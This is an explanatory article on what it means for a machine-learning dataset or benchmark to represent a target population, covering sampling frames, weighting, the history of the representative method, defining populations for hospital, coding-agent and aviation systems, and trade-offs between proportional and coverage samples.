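# Representativeness of machine-learning datasets: defining the target population and checking that the sample covers it

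## What it means for a dataset to represent a population

A machine-learning dataset is a collection of examples, such as photographs, patient records or programming tasks, that developers use to train or test a model. When a developer reports that a model answers 85% of a set of test questions correctly, readers assume the figure also holds for similar questions outside the set. This is an inference from a sample to a population, and statisticians have argued about such inferences since the 1890s, mostly over surveys of people. In the loosest sense, a dataset is representative if the inference is sound. But Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, had difficulty finding a generally accepted definition of a representative sample.

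### Population, frame and sample

Suppose a company has built a chatbot that answers medical questions and wants to know how often its answers are correct. The *target population* is everything the company wants to draw a conclusion about, say every question the public will send the chatbot in its first year. A *unit* is one member of that population, here a single question. The company cannot test the chatbot on every question, and most have not been asked yet, so it needs a list or other source to draw from, called the *sampling frame*. Here the frame is a log of one million questions that patients typed into a trial version at a group of city clinics. The company draws 2,000 questions from the log as its *sample*, and doctors grade the chatbot's answers to them. In machine learning, the sample would be called a test set, or a benchmark once the company fixes the questions and a scoring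 rule to compare different systems.

Each question in the log has some chance of ending up in the test set, which is its *inclusion probability*. The chances need not be equal. Say 20,000 of the logged questions concern emergencies, and the company draws 1,000 at random from those and 1,000 at random from the other 980,000. An emergency question then has an inclusion probability of 1 in 20, and any other question 1 in 980. If the chatbot gets 60% of the emergencies right and 90% of the rest, its plain score on the test set is 75%. But the company knows the chances, so it can let each sampled emergency stand for 20 logged questions and each of the others for 980:

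(20,000 × 0.60 + 980,000 × 0.90) / 1,000,000 = 0.894

The estimate for the whole log is 89.4%. Chasalow and Levy (2021) explain in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* that modern sampling theory requires only that the sampler know each unit's inclusion probability, so that it can serve as a weight. Nobody knows these probabilities for a convenience sample, which is made up of whatever was easy to get, so we can't calculate the estimate this way.

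Even a careful estimate of 89.4% describes the log, which can differ from the population in two ways. *Undercoverage* means that the frame lacks units that belong to the population, such as questions from rural users, from people who never visit a clinic, or about a disease that breaks out next winter. *Overcoverage* means that the frame includes units that do not belong, such as test messages from the company's own staff or questions about a sick dog. Official statistics can have both problems at once. In an example from the European Commission, statistics on causes of death should cover every resident who dies in a given year, but some countries have no information on residents who die abroad, and some count visitors who die inside the border. Statistics Canada's *Coverage and frames* also counts duplicates as overcoverage, and a chat log will have many of them because people resend a message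 when the reply is slow.

Undercoverage is usually the harder of the two to deal with. A grader who sees the sick-dog question can discard it, but a rural question that never reached the log has an inclusion probability of zero, so neither weighting the sample nor drawing more questions from the same log can recover it. The usual example is the American magazine *Literary Digest*'s poll on the 1936 presidential election. The social-research textbook *Bit by Bit* reports that the poll's frame was 10 million people whose names came mostly from telephone directories and car registration records. The poll failed publicly, and the pollster George Gallup blamed the magazine's faith in sheer numbers.

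### Six meanings of one word

If the company announces that its 2,000 questions are "representative", it could mean any of several things. In four articles from 1979 and 1980, the American statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller identified six uses of the term in newspapers, scientific papers and the statistical literature. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found all six in recent papers on machine-learning datasets.

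The emptiest use of "representative" is as plain praise, with no grounds given. For example, a set of time-sensitive questions from Wikipedia passages is called "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information" on its datasheet, a form on which creators describe their data. Wikipedia does not hold all such information, so the claim cannot be literally true.

Others call a sample representative when the collection method did not favour some units over others, which Kruskal and Mosteller called the absence of selective forces. Dataset creators mostly mention this sense to admit that their own method did favour some units. One team wrote that it had drawn a convenience sample at its own university, so ages skewed towards those of college students. Another avoided the biases of search engines by drawing images at random from a large uncurated collection, but noted that geographic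 bias remained and that it had added another bias by excluding every picture with a person in it.

A representative sample can also mean a *proportional sample*, a miniature of the population in which each group has the same share of the sample as of the population. The paper on AP-10K, a set of animal photographs for training models to recognise poses, says that the very uneven number of images per animal family reflects the true distribution of animals in the wild. Supporting that claim would require a count of wild animals, because photographers' habits could produce an uneven distribution just as easily. It is simpler to show that a sample is *not* proportional. A paper on a dataset of European church buildings notes that two thirds of the data came from Germany, France, the UK and Spain, and attributes this to how active the local Wikipedia communities were.

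A sample can also be representative in the sense that each member is typical of a group. One team chose names for its test items by taking the ten most frequent first names for each combination of race and gender, excluding unisex names. The resulting list contains no rare names, so it does not reflect the full range of American names.

Coverage asks for something from every relevant part of the population, whatever that part's share, much as Noah loaded the ark. The creators of a mosquito dataset put in both wild and laboratory-bred insects in order to capture the range of species. A sample of this sort, with enough of every relevant group, is a *coverage sample*, and the chatbot company's test set is on its way to being one, since half of its questions come from the 2% that are emergencies. (This "coverage" is a property of the sample. The "coverage" in undercoverage is a property of the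 frame. The words are an unlucky match.)

In the last usage, a paper calls its sample "representative" and then explains how the sample was drawn. Kruskal and Mosteller preferred this usage. A study that trained a model to predict suicide attempts comes close to it. The study described its sample as representative of US adults, then stated that the survey oversampled Black people, Hispanic people and adults aged 18 to 24, and that weights corrected for this. These details let readers see what the word means there. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard classify the study under "miniature" because the weights restore the population's proportions.

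Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard measured how common each usage is by reading 108 papers that introduced new datasets in the datasets track of NeurIPS 2021, a large machine-learning conference, and 32 from ICCV 2021, a computer vision conference. They added two categories of their own, one for synthetic data that imitates a real population and one for papers that do not discuss representativeness. A paper could fall into several categories.

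| Usage | NeurIPS 2021 (108 papers) | ICCV 2021 (32 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Term specified by the sampling method | 108 (100%) | 30 (94%) |
| Coverage | 66 (61%) | 27 (84%) |
| Selective forces, present or absent | 41 (38%) | 7 (22%) |
| Synthetic imitation | 18 (17%) | 5 (16%) |
| Miniature | 15 (14%) | 10 (31%) |
| Typical case | 14 (13%) | 4 (13%) |
| Unsupported claim | 10 (9%) | 2 (6%) |
| No statement | 2 (2%) | 1 (3%) |

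Nearly every paper includes some account of where its data came from, and coverage is by far the most common notion of representativeness. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suspect that the datasheet form is partly responsible, because its question about representativeness gives "geographic coverage" as the example. That may be true at NeurIPS, where the organisers recommended the form, but it does less to explain the even higher share of papers that use coverage at ICCV. The ICCV percentages also rest on so few papers that each one moves them by three points.

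The proportional sample, which is what most dictionaries and pollsters mean by "representative", appears in only 25 of the 140 papers. A reader who assumes that a "representative" dataset has the same group shares as the population is usually assuming something its creators did not say.

### From a representative sample to a representative method

The subject began with the idea that a sample should be a miniature of the population. Anders Kiær, the founder and first director of Norway's statistical office, argued for sampling at the International Statistical Institute's meeting in Berne in 1895. According to Brewer (2014), in *Three controversies in the history of survey sampling*, practically everyone then believed that only a complete count could yield useful information. The Bavarian statistician von Mayr told the meeting that one should not calculate where one could observe, and only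 a narrow majority agreed to continue discussing the matter.

Kiær (1897), in *The Representative Method of Statistical Surveys*, described two surveys that he thought had produced an "approximate miniature" of the country. For one, he took the census forms of men of certain ages whose surnames began with certain letters, which he considered as good as drawing lots. For the other, of some 80,000 adults, his colleagues divided the forms by county and main industry, and told the enumerators to visit rich and poor households as well as middle-class ones. He then compared the results with the census. The share of workers among men in the towns was close, at 52.5% in the second survey and 51.5% in the census, but the staff had adjusted the sample on occupation. They had not adjusted it on marriage, and 60% of the men in the survey were married, compared with 53% in the census. Kiær thought the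 enumerators might have had trouble finding young bachelors at home.

He was not very worried. He argued that if a small barrel and a large one show the same mixture wherever we can compare them, we can assume they match in the rest. The case of the married men gives reason to doubt that argument, but it took almost four decades for someone to make the objection fully.

Meanwhile, the dispute moved from whether to sample to how to sample. Lucien March suggested random selection in 1903, and Arthur Bowley worked out some of the theory and tried the method in Reading. The alternative was *purposive selection*, which meant choosing groups of units so that the sample's averages matched the population's on variables already known for the population. The Institute accepted both methods in 1925.

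Soon afterwards, the Italian statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani used purposive selection to decide which original sheets of the 1921 census to keep before the authorities destroyed the rest. Like anyone releasing a public dataset, they had to provide for research that nobody had thought of yet. They picked 29 of Italy's 214 districts so that the averages of seven variables came close to the national ones. The sample often matched the country poorly on other characteristics, and even for the seven chosen variables, the spread of values matched less well than the averages. Gini and Galvani came to doubt whether "a generally representative sample" had any precise meaning.

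Jerzy Neyman's answer was to attach the adjective to something else. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, gave up trying to define a representative sample and defined a representative *method* of sampling. Take some quantity X of the population, such as the chatbot's accuracy over the whole log. The method, together with a way of estimating, must yield for every possible sample S a pair of limits, X₁(S) and X₂(S), such that

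P( X₁(S) ≤ X ≤ X₂(S) ) ≥ ε

for a confidence level ε that the statistician picks in advance, say 0.99, and this must hold whatever the population is like. Random selection meets the condition, because the chances come from the draw itself. Purposive selection does not. Its estimates are good only if the known variables relate to the unknown ones in the way the statistician supposes (in the Italian case, along a straight line), and there is no way to check that short of the large enquiry that the sample was meant to save. When it works, Neyman thought, the credit belongs to the investigator's intuition and to luck.

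He recommended *stratified random sampling*, which means dividing the population into groups, or strata, and drawing at random within each. The chatbot company did this with its emergencies. For a survey of Polish workers, he had the country split into 113 strata and drew 1,621 small districts out of 123,383. Choosing 29 huge districts was riskier because the result depended on far fewer selections.

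A sample whose proportions differ greatly from the population's can still come from a representative method, as long as the inclusion probabilities are recorded. The method's guarantee holds over many draws, but a dataset is a single draw and can be a bad one. Chasalow and Levy quote the statistician Frederick Stephan, who remarked in 1939 that long-run guarantees offer little comfort to "the victim of a poor draw". From the 1970s, Richard Royall and others challenged Neyman's approach, arguing that inference should rest on an explicit model of the population instead of the random draw. Brewer holds that both approaches have their uses. Anyone who generalises from scraped data is relying on a model of the population, whether or not they have written it down.

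### Why no sample matches on everything

Matching an eighth variable, or a twentieth, would not have given Gini and Galvani a sample that matched the population on every variable, partly because there are too many combinations to match. Suppose each medical question is described by 20 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it is about a child, mentions a drug or contains a spelling mistake. A sample could have the right share of each attribute and still differ from the population, since spelling mistakes might be more common in questions that mention drugs in the population but not in the sample. The sample therefore has to match the combinations of attributes, and there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, of these. A test set of 2,000 questions can include fewer than 0.2% of them, and even the log of a million questions is too small to contain one of each.

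The same shortage appears with far fewer attributes when some groups are rare. A team trying to balance the demographics of ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, could do so for only one attribute at a time. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard report that the subgroups for race and gender combined had too few pictures.

Random selection reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. It works even on attributes nobody has measured or thought of. If half of the logged questions have some attribute, the share in a simple random sample of 2,000 will be within about 2.2 percentage points of 50% 19 times out of 20. But among 100 unrelated attributes, about five will probably fall outside their own 95% ranges.

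A sample can be compared with the population only on details of the population that are already known, and someone who knew all the details would not need a sample. Alan Stuart called this the "central paradox of sampling", as a survey specialist noted in a 2023 discussion on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Chasalow and Levy also object to the idea that a population contains a perfect miniature of itself. The miniature should then contain one too, and so on down to a sample too small for anyone to call representative. They borrow an illustration from Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Congress", in which a group tries to assemble delegates for all of humanity. One man might represent cattlemen, Uruguayans, men with red beards and people sitting in armchairs, and the only adequate congress turns out to be the whole world.

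So somebody has to choose the variables. For the chatbot, the urgency of a question matters a great deal, but the day of the week it arrived probably doesn't. That is a judgement about medicine and the purpose of the test, and it can't be derived from sampling theory.

### Three measurable concepts

Once the variables are settled, representativeness can be measured. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard reduce the uses of "representative" to three measurable concepts. They advise authors against claiming representativeness without support or saying nothing about it, since neither can be measured.

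*Reflection* is their name for what a proportional sample achieves, which is a distribution that mimics the population's. It can be measured by the distance between the two distributions. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, for instance, is the largest gap between their cumulative curves. The Wasserstein distance, in its simplest form, treats the distributions as two piles of earth and is the least work needed to turn one into the other.

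*Coverage* is about variety. For a variable with k categories, one measure is the Shannon entropy of the sample,

C = −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ

where sᵢ is the share of the sample in category i. It is highest when all the shares are equal. For data in the form of numerical vectors there is a geometric counterpart, the volume that the vectors span, which grows as they point in more different directions.

*Representatives* are single units that stand for a group, such as the name at the top of a frequency list. The average distance between a representative and the members of its group measures how well it represents them. A large distance means that the group is too varied for one example to represent.

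The first two conflict. Suppose that 70% of the logged medical questions are about symptoms, 20% about medicines, 8% about test results and 2% about emergencies. A proportional sample has the same shares, so its distance from the log is zero, and its entropy (with natural logarithms) is 0.85. A sample with equal shares of each type has an entropy of 1.39, the maximum for four categories, but its share of symptom questions is 45 percentage points lower than the log's. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, who also tried both kinds of sample on US census data, consider the contrast between proportional and equal samples the most important one for people who build AI systems.

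Unlike distance, entropy is computed from the sample alone, so a high score is evidence of variety only among the categories someone thought to list. The sample with four equal quarters would still get the maximum score of 1.39 if the company had forgotten that people also ask about mental health, because a missing category does not lower the score.

The older usages mostly fit this scheme: the miniature is reflection, the typical case is a representative, and the absence of selective forces can serve either reflection or coverage, depending on the aim. Kruskal and Mosteller accepted a vague use of "representative" as long as a description of the sampling followed, but Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard want authors to state first which concept they are aiming for, and offer a list of questions to help them do so. This seems right, because readers can't tell which concept to expect from a description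 of the procedure alone. The sampling of the 2,000 medical questions looks like a mistake to someone who expects reflection but quite sensible to someone who expects coverage.

### Representative for a use

Gelman told a reader that he did not think "representative sample" had a formal definition. He suggested that one could call a sample "representative if we could usefully use it to represent the population", which makes representativeness depend on what the sample is used for.

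The survey specialist who had quoted Stuart objected strongly. He said that sampling theory has exact names for most of what people mean by "representative", such as "stratified sample with proportionate allocation", and that the looser word works as a seal of approval that no single sample can earn. Gelman granted that almost no sample is completely representative, but kept the word as the name for what survey samplers are trying to achieve. The specialist is right where an exact name exists and the author hasn't bothered to use it. But his names describe procedures, and a person who downloads a finished dataset also has to judge whether its particular items suit a particular question, which is what Gelman's sense of the word is about.

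The same 2,000 questions can suit one purpose and not another. They work well for testing whether the chatbot recognises a heart attack, because 1,000 of them are emergencies. With the weights, they also work well for estimating how the chatbot would have performed on the clinics' log. They provide almost no information about rural users, however they are analysed. A researcher who finds the questions online without the inclusion probabilities and counts the correct answers will report 75%, which is the chatbot's accuracy for a population in which half of all questions are emergencies.

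## Defining the target population

Suppose a carmaker tests a camera system on photographs of 1,000 people in the street and reports that it detects 96% of pedestrians, above the 95% the regulator requires. Whether the system passes depends on what counts as a pedestrian. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues found the word hard to define in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021). Their dictionary defined a pedestrian as "a person going on foot", which leaves out wheelchair users. They tried "person" instead, but the dictionary defined that using "human", which also needs a definition.

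One reader of the carmaker's report goes by the dictionary, sees that all 1,000 people in the photographs were walking, and approves the system. A second reader thinks a pedestrian is anyone using the pavement. For her the photographs have a gap, since they show nobody in a wheelchair or on a scooter. Say such people are 3% of those the car will meet, and the system detects half of them. Its rate for her population is then

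0.97 × 0.96 + 0.03 × 0.50 = 0.946

and the system fails. Both readers started from the same score and neither made a mistake. The carmaker had not told them which population the score was for.

### The procedure

Anyone building a dataset can prevent this kind of disagreement by writing the definition down before collecting anything:

1. Write the sentence that the dataset should support, leaving a blank for the number.
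2. Name the unit that the number counts.
3. State which units belong and which don't, and where, when and under what conditions of use.
4. List the attributes on which units differ in ways that could change the result.
5. Name the sampling frame and write down what it misses.

The sampling frame comes last because people who start from a convenient source tend to define the population as whatever that source contains, so the source covers the population by definition. Convenience sampling is common. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that 27.0% of them used it, while 17.1% used random or stratified sampling.

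Finding the attributes usually takes the most work. In *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification*, Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2020) identified them for a system that reads railway signals from a camera on the train. One requirement was that the system work "day and night", which engineers would usually translate into a range of light levels, although a range of sun elevations would also work. Most attributes are not in the requirements. Picard and colleagues included speed because train drivers know from experience that it affects how well they can read a signal. A model may also be sensitive to conditions that make no difference to a driver, perhaps temperature, so the team followed the light from the signal to the camera's sensor and asked at each point what could alter the image. This added rain, camera vibration and the banking of the track, which tilts the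 signal in the picture.

A team can never be sure that such a list is complete, because what matters depends partly on the model, which may not exist yet when the team plans the dataset. Picard and colleagues suggest refining the two together.

### A population that can be listed

A network of six hospitals might want to test a model that uses patients' records to warn staff which patients are likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The sentence reporting the result might be: "Among adult stays at our six hospitals, the model warns staff in time in __% of those in which sepsis develops after admission."

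The unit here is a stay, not a patient, because the model starts afresh at each admission. If one patient in ten comes in four times a year and the others once, the frequent patients account for 31% of the stays. A team that samples patients and then looks at one stay each will underrepresent them. The sentence also covers only stays in which sepsis develops. The false-alarm rate concerns all the other stays and needs a separate sentence.

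The hospitals then set the boundaries of the population. They include everyone aged 18 or over who stays at least one night on any ward, but exclude patients who already have sepsis on arrival, because there is nothing left to predict. They also have to decide whether to include patients who transfer to another network before the outcome is known. The definition should cover the conditions of use as well, and explicitly include nights, because a model that needs blood results within two hours may do worse when the laboratory is slower.

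The attributes that could change the result include age, ward, recent surgery, reason for admission and which of the six hospitals the patient is in. Doctors would add others.

The sampling frame is the admissions register, with one row per stay. It may contain duplicates and day patients, and it may lack stays recorded on paper during a computer failure or stays from a hospital that joined the network last spring. An analyst can look for missing stays in laboratory or billing records, where they probably left a trace.

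Picard and colleagues point out that completeness is easy to define for the databases that aviation already uses, where it means something like "all runways and taxiways of all airport in France". It is nearly as easy to define for a hospital register, but the register lists only past stays, and the hospitals will use the model on next year's patients. The register can serve as a sampling frame for those patients only on the assumption that they resemble last year's. If the hospital network sells the model to hospitals elsewhere, it needs a new definition of the target population, and its register no longer covers that population.

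### A population that nobody can list

Suppose a benchmark's creators say it "measures coding ability". It tests coding agents, which are programs that edit and run code on a developer's instructions. No register lists all the requests people make to write code, and most of the requests that matter have not been made yet. The procedure still works, but each step requires more decisions.

A first attempt at the sentence is "The agent completes __% of the requests that professional developers make for changes to existing software." The unit seems to be a request, but developers often correct an agent halfway, which makes it unclear whether they made one request or two. The unit must also include the state of the code, because "fix the login page" is a different task in every program. The creators must decide whether to include students, requests for entirely new programs, and requests to explain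 code without changing it. They must also specify whether the agent may ask questions and how much time and money it may spend. The attributes would include the kind of task, the programming language, the size of the program, and how much the developer explains.

Benchmarks can target very different populations, as two from 2026 show. *REAP* (2026) describes a method for building a benchmark from the logs of a company's coding assistant. The resulting benchmark, Harvest, covers one company's code, most of it in Hack, a language that few other companies use. Refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and new features are the largest categories, and bug fixes make up less than a quarter. In the coding part of *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), bug fixes are 10 of the 80 tasks. The benchmark was deliberately designed to move away from "fix a bug, add a feature", and 46 of the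 tasks are not based on original code from a real project.

*RealSWE* (2026) matches the information in its task descriptions to SWE-chat, a collection of real user requests. Its descriptions average 1,417 characters, compared with 1,427 in SWE-chat and between 1,672 and 2,776 in four conventional benchmarks. This is a good match to how users write, but all 381 tasks are either bug fixes (192) or feature requests (189), so the benchmark contains none of the refactoring that is so common in Harvest.

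Suppose an agent completes 80% of bug fixes and 50% of everything else, wherever the tasks come from. It would score 65% on RealSWE's mix of tasks, 54% on WorkBuddy's and under 58% on Harvest's. Any of these scores could be called its coding ability. Such differences can also change which model comes first. *BenchBrowser* (2026), which presents a tool for finding the test items behind a claimed capability, notes that how benchmark creators frame a capability can reverse the ranking of models.

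No result could contradict the claim that a benchmark "measures coding ability." A paper on a benchmark like Harvest could instead state: "The agent completes 62% of the single-prompt requests for code changes that our developers sent to our assistant between January and June 2026, where completing a request means passing the tests we wrote for it." This claim is much less impressive, but a colleague can check it by drawing a fresh random sample of 1,000 requests from the same log, having tests written in the same way, and running the agent. If the agent completes 45% of them, something is wrong with the claim.

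The sampling frame for this target population is the log, which excludes other companies, other assistants, and every conversation in which the developer wrote a second message. Developers presumably write again when the first answer was bad. If so, excluding those conversations skews the sample towards requests the old assistant already handled well.

### Populations that change

The coding claim includes its months because populations change over time, and the hospitals' sentence should include a period too. For example, a hospital may buy a new blood analyser, a new infection may spread, or developers may move to another language. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) uses the term *data currency* for keeping a dataset representative over time. It assigns this job mainly to the system's operator, who has to make sure, for example, that the sensors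 in use are still the same as those that collected the data. The dataset's creators can help by writing down which changes would invalidate the claim, so that people know to watch for them. Applying a claim about January to June 2026 to 2027 requires the further assumption that the population hasn't changed in ways that matter, and people often make that assumption without noticing.

Sometimes the system changes the population. Developers ask an agent for what they think it can do, so a better agent will probably attract longer and harder requests than the ones in the log, and those requests do not exist until people start to use it. Its success rate may then fall after release even though the agent is as good as it was in testing.

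Using the sepsis model can also change the population it is tested on. Suppose 100 patients would develop sepsis and the model warns the staff about 80 of them. Early treatment then prevents sepsis in 40 of the 80. The hospitals record only the remaining 60 cases, 40 of which came with a warning, so the model's score drops from 80% to 67%. The 40 patients who avoided sepsis are not counted because the population includes only stays in which sepsis develops. One way to avoid this is to run the model for a few months without showing anyone the warnings, and to limit the claim to that period. For the coding agent, the creators can state which assistant the requests were addressed to and draw a second sample some months after release.

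### Postulating a population of test items

For an ability such as reasoning, there is not even an incomplete log to start from. *Measuring what Matters* treats a benchmark's items as a sample from a larger set of possible items, and recommends sampling so that they represent that set. The designer first has to define the set, with a rule for which items belong and a rule for how much each kind of item counts.

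Suppose the target population is all sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 9,999. There are 100 million of them, and a computer can sample them at random without a full list. If every sum is equally likely to be drawn, about 81% of the sample will consist of two four-digit numbers, and a sum of two one-digit numbers will appear on average once in a million draws. The designer could instead pick the length of each number first, with one, two, three and four digits equally likely, and then about one sum in 16 will have two one-digit numbers. A model that is perfect on short numbers but unreliable on long ones will score much higher under the second method. Neither method is mathematically more correct, so the designer has to choose based on what the score is for.

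The upper limit on the size of the numbers also matters. *Measuring what Matters* warns that a test with small numbers would not predict performance on larger ones, where language models did worse. A designer who wants to make claims about ten-digit sums must include them in the target population.

A designer might define the target population for a reasoning test as all problems in English that have three to ten stated premises, have exactly one conclusion that follows, and need no outside knowledge. Someone can write a program that produces such problems, and a model's score on a random sample of them then estimates its generalized accuracy, the share of correct answers expected over every problem the program could produce. Another designer might allow probabilities, diagrams or missing premises, and would define a different population with an equally good claim to the word "reasoning".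 It is therefore more accurate to describe the score as accuracy on problems that fit the chosen definition than as a measure of reasoning ability.

Defining the target population is easier for school subjects because a curriculum already limits what belongs. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) borrows a principle from educational testing, that a score is meaningful only to the extent that the tasks represent the intended domain, and states that its scores reflect performance rather than underlying competence. That limit seems right, because sampling can support a generalization from 500 science questions to all questions of that kind, but a conclusion about what a model understands needs a further argument.

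### Can a dataset stand for general ability?

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that some populations are too large for any dataset to represent. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. After walking through a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, he opens a door labelled "Everything Else", which leads outside.

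The ImageNet paper described the dataset as "the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world". The GLUE paper presented its collection of English-language tests as a step towards general-purpose language understanding. People came to treat scores on these benchmarks as signs of progress in vision or language as a whole.

Raji and colleagues also argue that a test of a general ability would need tasks chosen systematically or from a theory of that ability. GLUE's tasks came from 30 suggestions, gathered informally from colleagues and narrowed down mainly by practical criteria such as licences, awkward formats and whether models still had room to improve. The resulting set has gaps that a linguist would notice, such as the proper handling of negation. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a hierarchy of English words that other researchers had built for another purpose.

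They also assume that every dataset reflects a particular point of view. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States, and China and India contributed about 1% each. Searching in Hindi instead of English would have produced very different pictures of weddings and spices.

Finally, they argue that enlarging the dataset does not help, because understanding language takes open-ended knowledge of the world, and a dataset of any size leaves some of that knowledge out. They conclude that no dataset can measure general ability, and that presenting one as if it could is misleading.

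The argument depends mainly on the premise about open-endedness. The facts about GLUE and ImageNet show that two influential benchmarks were poor samples, but a more careful team could work from a linguistic theory or collect pictures from every country. The argument doesn't depend on datasets being finite, because a random sample of 2,000 sums gives a good estimate for 100 million of them, and would do so for an infinite supply. Sampling requires a boundary and a way to draw from what lies inside it, and "everything one can see" has neither. Nobody can say whether a blurred photo of a Lagos market should be more or less likely to enter the sample than an X-ray of a suitcase, so there are no inclusion probabilities and no defined quantity to estimate. I know of no sampling method that solves this problem.

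This objection applies only to domains without a boundary. School science, a company's request log and sums up to 9,999 can all be sampled. Raji and colleagues agree, and recommend benchmarks for "concrete, well-scoped and contextualized tasks". For broader questions they suggest other methods, such as audits, close analysis of a system's errors, and sets of items that each probe one skill. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) takes nearly the same position. It rejects benchmarks as measures of general intelligence but accepts them where the benchmark's task is itself the goal, as in reading radiographs.

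Defenders of general benchmarks can still argue, without relying on sampling, that a test may predict success on tasks unlike its own items, much as a grip-strength test can indicate something about a patient's health. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) recommends that researchers measure how success on a benchmark relates to success on a range of real-world tasks. The museum argument doesn't rule this out, but the evidence covers only the tasks and systems that the researchers compared, so they still have to say which tasks those were.

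### The operational domain

Safety engineers have to define such boundaries before their systems can be certified. The car industry introduced the term *operational design domain* for the conditions under which a system is designed to function. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has adapted the term in its guidance on machine learning. An applicant defines an operational domain for the whole system and a more detailed design domain for the part that contains the model. Both consist of parameters, such as altitude or image brightness, each with a permitted range that may depend on the values of other parameters. Cappi and colleagues define the population as every observation that the system could make within the domain.

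*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives an example specification for take-off that allows speeds from zero to Mach 0.4 (40% of the speed of sound) and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Heavy aircraft such as cargo planes can often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. The designers may have meant to exclude cargo planes, or they may have forgotten them, in which case the limit should be something like Mach 0.5. The specification fits both explanations, so two readers can infer different target populations even from a definition with exact figures.

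In this example, there are too few data on take-offs below sea level to train a model, so the engineers restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above. The rest of the system must still handle those take-offs. The model's test score therefore applies to a smaller population than the aircraft will meet, and nobody should quote it for the whole system.

Ranges alone do not show how often each condition occurs. Cappi and colleagues recommend that a test of operational performance contain conditions in the proportions expected in use. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, found that EASA's guidance leaves unclear where those proportions should come from, and proposed an order in which to try the possible sources. Under their proposal, developers should use real-world data if they have them,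 and otherwise data from a representative simulation. If they have neither, they may assume a distribution that makes physical sense, such as a uniform or normal one. If they cannot do that, they consult experts or existing standards. If none of these options is available, they mark the parameter as undefined and investigate further.

This order is sensible, but the quality of the evidence falls quickly further down it. If a developer assumes that aircraft approach from all directions equally often and then generates test cases to match, a perfect fit shows only that the generator followed the assumption. Stefani and colleagues require developers to record where each distribution came from, so readers can at least see when this has happened.

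Delseny and colleagues write more bluntly that if the distribution of the population is unknown, it is impossible to demonstrate that a sample from it is representative. They have a proportional sample in mind, and they are right about a finished dataset of unknown origin. But the claim does not hold in general. The hospital network can draw stays at random from a complete register and rely on Neyman's guarantee without knowing the distribution, because the guarantee comes from the random draw. The claim does hold for street scenes, since nobody can draw at random from all those a car will ever encounter. Delseny and colleagues doubt that representativeness is possible even in theory for classifying images in an open environment, and EASA's guidance similarly calls it impossible to codify every background that could appear in an image.

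Engineers can narrow the domain. Delseny and colleagues say that engineers must restrict a model's use where its operational domain is not fully known. They contrast street scenes with a set of nearly 90,000 mammograms for detecting breast cancer. Every mammogram shows the same part of the body and comes from a carefully calibrated process, so most of the variation comes from factors doctors can name, such as age, genetics and body size, and a team can sample with those in mind. Delseny and colleagues consider the same approach futile for recognising objects in video unless engineers severely restrict the domain.

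## Choosing between a proportional sample and a coverage sample

A team that has defined its target population still has to decide how many units to take from each part of it. Suppose a bank wants to test a speech recogniser on its customers' phone calls. A test item is one recorded sentence, and the model passes if it gets every word right. People who learned the language as adults, group B, speak 5% of the sentences, and everyone else is group A. The bank can pay typists to transcribe 1,000 sentences for comparison. The model gets 90% of A's sentences right and 80% of B's, though the bank doesn't know this yet, so its accuracy over all calls is

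0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.895

A proportional sample has 950 sentences from A and 50 from B, and the simplest coverage sample has 500 of each.

### What 1,000 items can buy

For n random items from a group on which the model's accuracy is p, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

With 50 sentences from B, the margin of error is 11 points either way, so the bank could well measure 72% or 88%. With 500, it is 3.5 points. The bank may not detect from the proportional sample that the model does worse on B, because the true gap is 10 points and the margin of error on the gap is 11. A proportional sample would need 10,000 sentences to measure B to within 3.5 points.

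The equal split, like the chatbot's test set, gives a misleading plain average, here 85%. Weighting the groups by 0.95 and 0.05 brings the estimate back to 89.5%, but the margin of error is 2.5 points instead of the proportional sample's 1.9, because half the sample comes from a group that has only a twentieth of the weight.

| Sentences from A / B | Margin for A | Margin for B | Margin for all calls | Margin for all calls if B's share is 30% |
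|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 / 50 | 1.9 | 11.1 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 700 / 300 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 500 / 500 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The last column shows the case where the bank expands to a city where group B speaks 30% of the sentences. If the model does as well on each group there as it does at home, its accuracy will be 87%, and the bank can estimate this by reweighting the old test results. The proportional sample gives a poor estimate because 30% of the weight now falls on only 50 sentences. Reweighting will not help with either sample if callers in the new city have an accent that neither group had.

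For most purposes, the 700/300 split seems best. It measures B almost as well as the equal split and adds only 0.2 points to the margin for all calls. But dividing the same number of sentences among more groups widens the margin for each. If the bank wanted to cover 20 accents, an equal split would leave 50 sentences for each, and the margin for an accent with 80% accuracy would again be 11 points.

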